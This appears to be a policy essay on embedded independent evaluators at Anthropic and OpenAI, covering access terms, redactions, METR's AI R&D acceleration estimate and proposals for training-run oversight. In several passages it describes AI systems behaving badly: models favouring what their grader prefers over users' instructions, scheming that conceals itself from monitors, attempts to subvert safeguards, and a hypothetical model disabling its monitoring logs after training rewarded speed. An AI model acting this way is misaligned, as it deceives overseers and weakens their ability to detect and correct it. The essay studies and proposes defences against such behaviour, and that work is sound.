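On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

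On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table shows how much they differ from each other and from METR's work at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Team and time | Main question | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with no planned end | How risky are Anthropic's models and the way it develops them? | Internal tools and information, with employee-like access |
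| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Do models try to subvert the safeguards on themselves or their successors? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier training and tests |
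| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | What misbehaviour did OpenAI miss in its largest training run of one kind, and how good is its monitoring? | Checkpoints, test results and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | The model's internal computations |

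Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on how models behave when they are aware of being tested and on training meant to stop them scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in this joint work, models increasingly favoured what their grader seemed to prefer over users' instructions during one stage of training. An evaluator with that experience knows which problems to look for, although years of joint research can also make it harder to see OpenAI's methods as an outsider would.

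METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI selected the run, but METR can set its own priorities and decide what to search for within it. This freedom is valuable because METR is looking for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

Goodfire's researchers will instead study the internal computations of OpenAI's models. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, who will use the findings to monitor and fix training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

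Goodfire may still do more than any of the other evaluators to make OpenAI's models safer, and it plans to publish some of what it learns. But its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, while an independent assessment has to help outsiders decide whether to believe OpenAI. Counting Goodfire as a fourth independent evaluator would exaggerate how much independent checking OpenAI has agreed to.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which Accenture gained by helping businesses and governments adopt it. Because Accenture earns money from the spread of AI and has entered such a large joint venture with one developer, it will find it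 hard to show the commercial distance that the Forum's first condition requires.

### What evaluators can see, and whom they can talk to

Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own, which is close to the Forum's condition on access. OpenAI's pilots fall well short of that condition. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce has more access than outside evaluators have generally had, but that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

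Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Its staff can use some of their own tests and tools. They can also request more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

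That right to publish refusals is a good safeguard against a company that wants to look open while hiding something specific. It works less well against limits that both sides accepted at the start, because Transluce may not know enough about OpenAI's other tests to ask for the right one. Six weeks is also much shorter than the one to two years that resident inspectors needed to learn a nuclear plant. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

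The rules on talking to employees have drawn the sharpest criticism. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has pre-approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

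Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The attestation rule has some merit. Employees can be wrong, and Apollo can still use what they say to look for evidence that it can publish. The approved list is harder to defend. An engineer who thinks a manager has ignored a danger can't quietly tell Apollo, because OpenAI will learn of the contact early on. A tip of this kind exposed the sleeping operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. An arrangement that discourages such tips gives up one of the main benefits of having reviewers on site.

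OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

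OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, and a first trial with narrow rules may be wiser than a broad one that ends after a leak. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, because a six-week trial doesn't provide employee-like access, though it could lead to it later.

### What evaluators can publish

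According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over METR's published conclusions but has the right to remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR can therefore tell the public that it disagrees with Anthropic but may be unable to explain why.

OpenAI's terms have a similar effect. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages subversion and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable.

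Apollo and Transluce can tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions, and METR has the same right at Anthropic. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency". These terms are better than those in the 2025 contracts, which required OpenAI's approval for each publication. The Forum's transparency condition allows redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The terms still fall short of that condition because they allow redaction of "non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator is there to see.

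The most awkward restriction is that Transluce can publish results only about released models, even though it can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Part of the case for embedding evaluators was that danger may arise during internal use, but the pilot's public report can't cover such use.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The findings on internal models will reach people above OpenAI's managers. Whether that protects anyone depends on the committee, because outsiders won't know what it has read and can't ask why if it doesn't act.

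### Payment, selection and appeals

Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and provide its equipment and temporary workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Companies supply METR with access and free tokens, the units they use to charge for their models.

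Refusing payment removes one of the incentives that corrupted pollution audits in Gujarat, but an evaluator can still depend on the company in other ways. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but METR's staff work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. More importantly, METR can't study an AI company from the inside unless the company lets it in. An evaluator that wants to keep this access may avoid disputes that could end it, just as bank examiners in New York avoided confrontation to keep information flowing.

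The companies also chose their evaluators. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds for screening, but a company could also use them to exclude a difficult evaluator. Transluce could reduce that risk by publishing any rejections, as it plans to do for access.

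If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises it with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and it can also approach the committee directly. The Forum asked for this kind of direct contact with a company's board. Still, every stage of the appeal takes place within OpenAI or the foundation above it.

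OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which are waits before someone moves between the evaluator and the company. These waits are especially useful in this field because the people who can evaluate an AI company are often the people it wants to hire.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first major result of this deeper access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If AI does more and more of the work of building its successors, a company may start to improve its models faster than it can learn to control them.

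Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of this happened before Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access in mid-October, so a larger team with standing access may be able to find more.

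METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and a clear measure of success. METR called it highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The estimate's main measurement uses an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Anthropic has its own version of this index.

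| Way of measuring | Speed since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A figure of 1.9 means one year brought nearly two years' worth of progress at the old rate, whereas 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR offered two explanations for why the figure was lower when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. The index alone doesn't settle the question, so METR's confidence had to come partly from other evidence.

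METR also guessed, again stressing its uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest arithmetic, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further.

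### What the public risk report had left out

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up in its research from AI, but one that still fell short of doubling the pace. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

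METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

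The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it misled readers by giving a firm answer where Anthropic's own researchers had a borderline result. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this from the public report. In May, METR could only point out that Anthropic's evidence was weak, but by November it could say what better evidence showed and how the company had simplified that evidence.

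In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold. METR's finding may have contributed, but the timing alone can't show how much. Anthropic based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not simply accept METR's view of the July models.

### A committee asks for the evidence

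Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

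Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how it speeds up research would help competitors do the same, which would defeat the purpose of Amodei's call to slow down. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over those competitors. Both motives would lead the company to hide the same material, so an outsider can't tell how much of it Anthropic withheld for safety.

METR said that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. That makes its absence more important, because another team with the same evidence might have reached a different figure. Anthropic had said in October that evaluators would share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, but in this case readers mostly have to trust METR's judgement.

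On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the omitted information was commercially very sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White also accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

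Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public report, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's second request avoids most of the problem raised in Anthropic's letter, because competitors would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. The remaining risk is a leak like the one that ruined the LIGHT trial. A parliamentary committee may also lack the expertise to interpret ambiguous research data. A second team of evaluators could better check METR's reasoning, but the committee, unlike evaluators, can hold the company to account in public.

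### Are these evaluators a real check?

Before METR published its assessment, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic because it was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

The first objection relies on METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for financial auditors, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't make it easier to write an unwelcome report about a friend's work.

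METR's record is some evidence that it has stayed independent of the companies it reviews. In May it told Anthropic that a risk report didn't support its own conclusion. In November it concluded that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, although Anthropic's public report implied that they hadn't. It also investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with it in November. A captured evaluator would probably have written softer reports, and companies would probably have chosen a different evaluator if they wanted only praise.

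This record is less impressive than it looks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already named the acceleration of AI research as his first concern in September. METR's main conclusion supported what he was saying publicly, so Anthropic could broadly agree with it without giving up much. The criticism of the August report was less welcome, but it was about how the company had described its progress. Neither finding required Anthropic to change or delay a model.

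Gyges has a strong point on staffing. METR's team at Anthropic has grown from the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to six, but METR is also assessing OpenAI. Working at both companies lets METR compare them, as NRC specialists compare nuclear plants. It could also miss the same danger at both if it shares a blind spot with the industry. This is why the Forum asks, in its second condition, for several organisations with different expertise. OpenAI's three independent assessors partly meet that condition.

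Other critics doubt that access alone is worth much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make sure that evaluators' results are useful. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. METR's expertise is not in much doubt, but the redactions in its report make its work very hard to repeat.

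Former OpenAI safety researchers went further and found the conditions of OpenAI's pilots unacceptable, according to Mowshowitz. Transluce evidently decided that limited access was better than none, even though its chief executive had signed the Forum's letter asking for much more. Each evaluator that accepts weak terms makes it easier for a company to offer them to the next one. But an evaluator that refuses learns nothing about the company, and OpenAI could have replaced Transluce with an evaluator that complained less. Transluce's acceptance is easier to defend because it published its terms, including the unflattering ones, before starting.

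Evaluators and companies both say that embedding is not meant to ensure safety by itself. Transluce writes that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of transparency and oversight. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. These are reasonable replies to anyone who expects METR to run Anthropic's safety programme, but they don't address Gyges's objection about authority, because a company that remains responsible for safety also keeps the power to ignore its evaluators or send them away. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic have so far been about evidence and wording, and a company can accept such disagreements far more easily than advice to stop training a model.

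## Adapting the three models to AI companies

A nuclear licensee can't dismiss its resident inspectors, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI could dismiss its evaluators. Trial boards and aircraft designees also have the backing of a federal agency. Anyone copying these models for AI would first have to establish some of that backing.

### Government inspectors at AI companies

NRC resident inspectors can go anywhere in a plant because its owner needs a federal licence to run it. American AI companies don't need a licence to train a model, so Congress would have to create a separate right of access and penalise companies that refuse it. The right would have to cover models that the company uses only internally, records of how it trained them, internal messages about safety, and private conversations with staff. Like bank examiners, inspectors would also need discretion over what to ask for next, because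 a company can prepare for a fixed list of questions.

AI companies are easier to supervise than reactors in one respect, because there are fewer of them. At most about half a dozen American companies build the most advanced models, while the NRC has to staff more than 50 sites. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest banks. Teams of that size at five AI companies would require 75 to 100 inspectors, and compulsory fees could pay for them, as they do at the NRC.

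The inspectors might not have to be in the building every day. Someone has to visit a nuclear plant to see whether a valve is closed, but an inspector can read an AI company's computer logs from anywhere. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Having a desk at the company would still be useful, because the most sensitive files are safer if they never leave the premises, and an engineer with a worry is more likely to mention it to someone who works nearby.

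Hiring would probably be the hardest part. AI companies pay far more than ordinary federal salaries, so Congress would have to authorise special pay. Inspectors who handle a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) might need security clearances, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers in the field. The NRC can spend two years training an inspector because reactors change slowly, but an AI inspector's training could be out of date before it ended.

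Rotating inspectors would also be harder among AI companies than among nuclear plants. The NRC moves inspectors among dozens of plants whose operators keep few secrets from one another. An inspector rotated out of one of five AI companies will probably go next to a competitor, and will know how the first company trains its models. Six months of research at the agency between postings would let some of that knowledge become outdated, but the agency would be paying inspectors who weren't inspecting in the meantime.

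Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants constant oversight of AI companies without government staff in their offices. He proposes that outside evaluators work permanently inside the companies, where they could read internal messages and logs, ask executives for meetings, and contact government directly. They would also investigate incidents. He says companies have given evaluators as little as six days to do this.

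Leicht doubts that the government has the expertise to do this itself. He also expects federal agencies to keep fighting over AI policy, so expertise built inside the losing agency might be wasted. Evaluators already know the companies' people and jargon, and he would rather keep political officials out of private businesses.

This familiarity also makes capture more likely. Leicht replies that evaluators can be tougher once the government guarantees their access. The Gujarat experiment gives him some support, but it removed the factories' control over paying auditors as well as over choosing them.

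Enforcement is the weaker part of Leicht's plan. The evaluators would have no powers of their own, so officials would have to decide whether to act on their warnings. At first, with no law in place, someone at the White House would phone the company, which would comply for fear of the consequences. Formal agreements with government departments would follow, then perhaps an industry body that sets standards, and eventually legislation. Leicht calls the informal stage objectionable but doubts that anything better is available soon. He may be right about the politics, but this informality would also let an official stop a review by phone, and the public might never find out.

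### A board that watches training runs

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes something close to a trial board's early looks at the results. Apollo is mainly worried about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model could escape detection at the end of training if it was careful about when to misbehave and its reasoning was too hard to read. Earlier checkpoints might reveal the scheming, because the model may show a tendency for a while before learning to conceal it. Apollo is very uncertain how likely this is.

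An assessment could use three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What the evaluators examine | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | How saved copies of the model behave in tests | A tendency that appears during training and later disappears from view |
| Training data | Examples, practice tasks, rewards and the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded the bad behaviour |
| Decisions | The developer's record of what it saw and what it changed | Whether the developer fixed a problem or trained away its visible signs |

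The record of decisions is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer notices alarming reasoning in a model's chain of thought and adds training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible. After many rounds, though, the developer has in effect selected a model whose reasoning looks good, and a board that saw only the final results would find them reassuring.

For these assessments to work like a clinical trial's monitoring board, before training begins the developer and the board would have to agree on the tests, the dates of the interim reviews, and the results that would require a pause. The board would also need its own analysts, just as trial boards have independent statisticians.

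Like a drug company, the developer would have to give up seeing some of the results, but for a different reason. A drug company that saw them might change the trial to suit its product. An AI developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to, and the results are then weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The board could therefore keep one set of tests secret and tell the developer only what kind of problem it had found. This would slow repairs, because engineers usually want to see the exact failure. If the board had a second secret set, it could give the engineers examples from the first and still check whether the repair worked more generally.

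The hardest problem is deciding what to count. A heart trial can count deaths, but the AI disasters that people most want to prevent are rare or have never happened, and clean tests can't rule them out. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean tests a board could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need about three million clean tests to lower that limit to one in a million. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out five million tasks a day could still average up to five failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as at work, which evaluators doubt.

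A board would have to count warning signs instead, such as attempts to switch off monitoring or reasoning about how to influence future training. It could compare each checkpoint with the one before, but the earlier checkpoint is a much poorer control than a placebo group because the model becomes more capable between checkpoints. A rise in misbehaviour may partly reflect new abilities, while a fall could mean either better behaviour or better concealment, a problem that trial boards don't face when they count deaths.

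Developers could sometimes run a comparison of their own. They already restart training from an earlier checkpoint when something goes wrong. A developer that suspected a set of practice tasks was teaching a model to interfere with its monitoring could continue training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with those tasks and one without. If only the first copy began to interfere, the tasks were probably the cause. This would take extra computing power, and it would identify the cause of one problem without showing that the rest of the model was safe.

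### Company engineers with duties to a regulator

The AI equivalents of the FAA's designees would be employees of Anthropic or OpenAI who approved parts of the company's safety work on a regulator's behalf. They would know more than any visitor, and the companies could appoint them quickly. However, a designee has to determine whether a design complies with a rule, and AI has few rules precise enough for that. An engineer can't certify that a model is "safe" in the way an FAA designee certifies that an aircraft can survive an open thrust reverser.

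Some narrower statements would suit designees better. A designee might certify that the company's monitoring covers every place where a model runs internally, or that no agent can change its own permissions. A second person with access to the same records could check both statements.

The regulator would need to approve each appointment, talk to designees without going through their managers, and punish interference. It would also need enough experts of its own to choose what to delegate, instead of relying on the company's list as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. A government that can't yet hire those experts would probably repeat the FAA's mistakes, and do so faster.

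An internal audit function is a more modest alternative, which the researcher Jonas Schuett has proposed for developers of advanced AI. Internal auditors are employees too, but they report to the board of directors instead of to the managers whose work they check. A company could set this up without a new law. It would help directors who want to know what is going wrong, including when managers have withheld that information. But internal auditors have no duty to the public, and if the directors decide to launch despite a warning, the auditors have nobody else to tell. Requiring them to report serious problems to a regulator would make them more like designees.

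### Four levels of assurance

Outsiders need to know how much reviewers could have discovered, whoever the reviewers are. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give very uncertain estimates of what each would cost.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a little internal information | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
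| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs, computing records, safety documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model, and any system or decision | Deception that also defeats the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and the hardware itself | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

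The levels are meant to keep auditors from letting readers apply a correct but narrow conclusion to the whole company. An auditor might show that a company's public chatbot is well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions goes unexamined. A conclusion can also become outdated when the company gives the same model a new tool or loosens a filter. Strong security around the public product does little good if a thief can copy the model's weights from a training system.

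At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests but accept most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's tests, compare its written rules with what staff say happens, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. AAL-3 adds a record of how the company uses its computing power, so a large secret training run would leave computing time unaccounted for. AAL-4 is for people who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Several teams would make unannounced inspections and take apart samples of hardware, and employees could earn rewards for exposing hidden computers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might eventually need this level to check each other's promises.

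They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of advanced AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. The last two dates depended on large investments.

The 2026 pilots combine features of different levels. The six-week length of Transluce's work at OpenAI is typical of AAL-1, but Transluce can read internal safety documents, which is AAL-2 access. METR's work at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 and is open-ended like AAL-3, but METR doesn't have the authority to examine anything it likes.

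The scheme's rule that the audited company must not pay its auditors appears only at AAL-3. Independent payment needs no new technology and was part of the package that worked in Gujarat, so it would make sense to require it from the start.

The levels also measure only what auditors can find out. Even an AAL-4 audit would change nothing if the company could ignore it.

### Testing a developer's claims

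Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more focused method, in which evaluators take a developer's safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) then names four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues to build advanced AI. All four concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the safeguards on itself or its successors. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI examines one area for each claim.

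| Claim | What could disprove it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Practice tasks that rewarded the model for it |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | A better test in which the model attempts it |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | A single record of an attempt |
| The developer would detect subversive reasoning | A planted example that the monitors miss |

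To check the claim about internal use, for example, the evaluators would first agree on which models and dates it covers and what counts as an attempt. They would then compare the company's computing records with its monitoring logs. If a fifth of the sessions had no logs, the claim would be unsupported for those sessions, even if nothing had gone wrong in them.

Next they would search the remaining logs and read a random sample by hand. If they read 3,000 sessions and found no attempts, they could use the 3/*n* rule to estimate that the rate was below about one in 1,000. With ten million sessions, they could still have missed up to 10,000 attempts. In a careful report, they would give that limit rather than declare the claim true.

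The claim about detection is the most important, because the other three depend on it. If monitors can't recognise subversive reasoning, then clean logs, tests and training data are weak evidence. Evaluators can measure detection by planting examples of such reasoning, but the examples they invent may be easier to spot than the reasoning of a model that is trying to hide it.

Claim-based testing puts the burden of proof on the company, just as FAA rules require the manufacturer to show that a design complies. It also gives a small team a clear place to start. But a company may make only claims it can defend. Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an older system, and a reviewer who tested that description might never have asked what would happen if a single sensor failed. Apollo reduces this risk by naming the claims itself. However, its four claims cover only subversion, so a company could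 satisfy them all and still have a model that helps people make biological weapons.

### What the law gives reviewers

American states have acted first, mostly by requiring companies to publish information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar publication and reporting duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law puts an outside reviewer inside a company or gives one the power to stop a model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

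Illinois goes further with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028. This gives independent review a legal basis, but requiring an audit does not by itself give anyone the power to halt a developer's work. A developer with three large training runs a year could also finish at least three more models before the first audit begins.

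Whether the laws in California, New York and the European Union work will probably depend on outside reviewers having deep access. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without it, outsiders may soon be unable to check claims about loss of control, which would undermine these laws.

The European Union has the strongest powers to stop a product. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers, The Next Web reported that month. These powers resemble the FDA's more than the NRC's, because they apply when a company wants to sell something. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers a company's internal testing, which is when the break-in at Hugging Face happened.

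Federal legislation has largely stalled, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. That could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist. The FRONTIER Act, an existing bill, refers to an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. Leicht would sharpen its language and attach it to a bill with better prospects, but he doubts Congress will act in time.

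In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced AI. Embedding evaluators in companies would give reviewers access, and the speed limits imply that somebody could order a company to slow down. The evaluators' independence would depend on who chose and paid them. Amodei's support is useful because it makes it harder for Anthropic, his company, to call such duties unworkable. It is also a reason for legislators to examine the details closely, since Anthropic would be subject to them.

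California may act before Congress. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill with its own "speed limits."

### A worked design

A hypothetical developer has 3,000 employees, of whom 600 train models, run them internally or work on their safety. It does three large training runs a year, each lasting four months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, the security controls and permissions of those agents, and the alignment of its models. The workload below starts from that list.

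| Work | Estimate | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 3 runs × 3 people × 6 months | 4.5 |
| Monitoring of internal agents | Continuous | 3 |
| Agents' permissions and security | Continuous | 2 |
| Incidents, interviews and tips from staff | Continuous | 1.5 |
| Leadership and reports | Continuous | 1 |
| Total | | 12 |

The six months for each run include one month beforehand to agree the tests and limits and one afterwards to write up the results. Twelve people is twice the size of METR's team at Anthropic, and somewhat fewer than the Federal Reserve assigned to a large bank. The other terms could look like this:

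| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who employs the reviewers? | Two outside evaluation organisations employ nine, and a federal office employs three |
| Who chooses and pays them? | The federal office, from compulsory fees on all large developers |
| What can they see? | Every model and checkpoint, training data, decision records, monitoring logs and safety messages, and any employee in private |
| To whom do they report? | The federal office and the company's board, at the same time |
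| What can they publish? | A report every quarter, including findings on internal models; the office settles disputes over redactions |
| Who can stop a run? | A named federal official, who can order a 14-day pause and extend it with written reasons; the company can appeal to a court |
| How long do they stay? | Three years, then six months at the federal office before any move to a competitor |

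The design borrows the resident inspectors' daily presence but keeps most of the expertise in outside organisations, as Leicht suggests. The three federal employees have the legal power to demand documents. Using two evaluation organisations lets readers see where the organisations disagree. Quarterly reports follow GovAI's minimum. Reviewers can't stop a run, so they don't have to judge their own decisions.

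Suppose that in the second run of the year, the reviewers give each of five checkpoints 20,000 secret tasks. The second checkpoint tries to disable its monitoring in 4 tasks, and the third in 19. The formula that trial boards use to compare deaths gives a z-score of about 3.1 for this difference. That is above the limit of 3 agreed beforehand, so the official orders a pause.

The reviewers then examine only the training data used between those two checkpoints. They find a set of practice tasks that rewarded the model for finishing quickly, even when it had switched off a log to save time. The company removes the tasks and resumes training from the second checkpoint. The reviewers record the change and use a second set of secret tasks to check that the model has stopped disabling its monitoring in general, not just in the situations the first set covered.

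False alarms would delay the company only slightly at this limit. If the reviewers track 20 kinds of behaviour at five looks in each of three runs a year, they make 300 comparisons. Chance alone pushes a z-score above 3 about once in 740 comparisons, so the company would have about 0.4 false alarms a year and lose roughly six days. A limit of 2 would catch problems earlier but cause about seven false alarms a year. These would pause runs for over three months in total, and the company would soon lobby to abolish the rule.

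The number of people per reviewer gives a rough idea of whether the team is large enough. The nuclear figure assumes a plant with 600 employees.

| | People | Reviewers | People per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant, all employees | 600 | 2 | 300 |
| Boeing's ODA unit and the FAA office overseeing it | 1,500 | 47 | 32 |
| Hypothetical developer, all employees | 3,000 | 12 | 250 |
| Hypothetical developer, model and safety staff | 600 | 12 | 50 |

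The developer looks slightly better covered than a nuclear plant, but the plant's resident inspectors also have help from regional specialists. The Boeing ratio makes coverage look better than it was, because it counts only the people who did delegated work and leaves out the thousands of engineers whose designs they approved.

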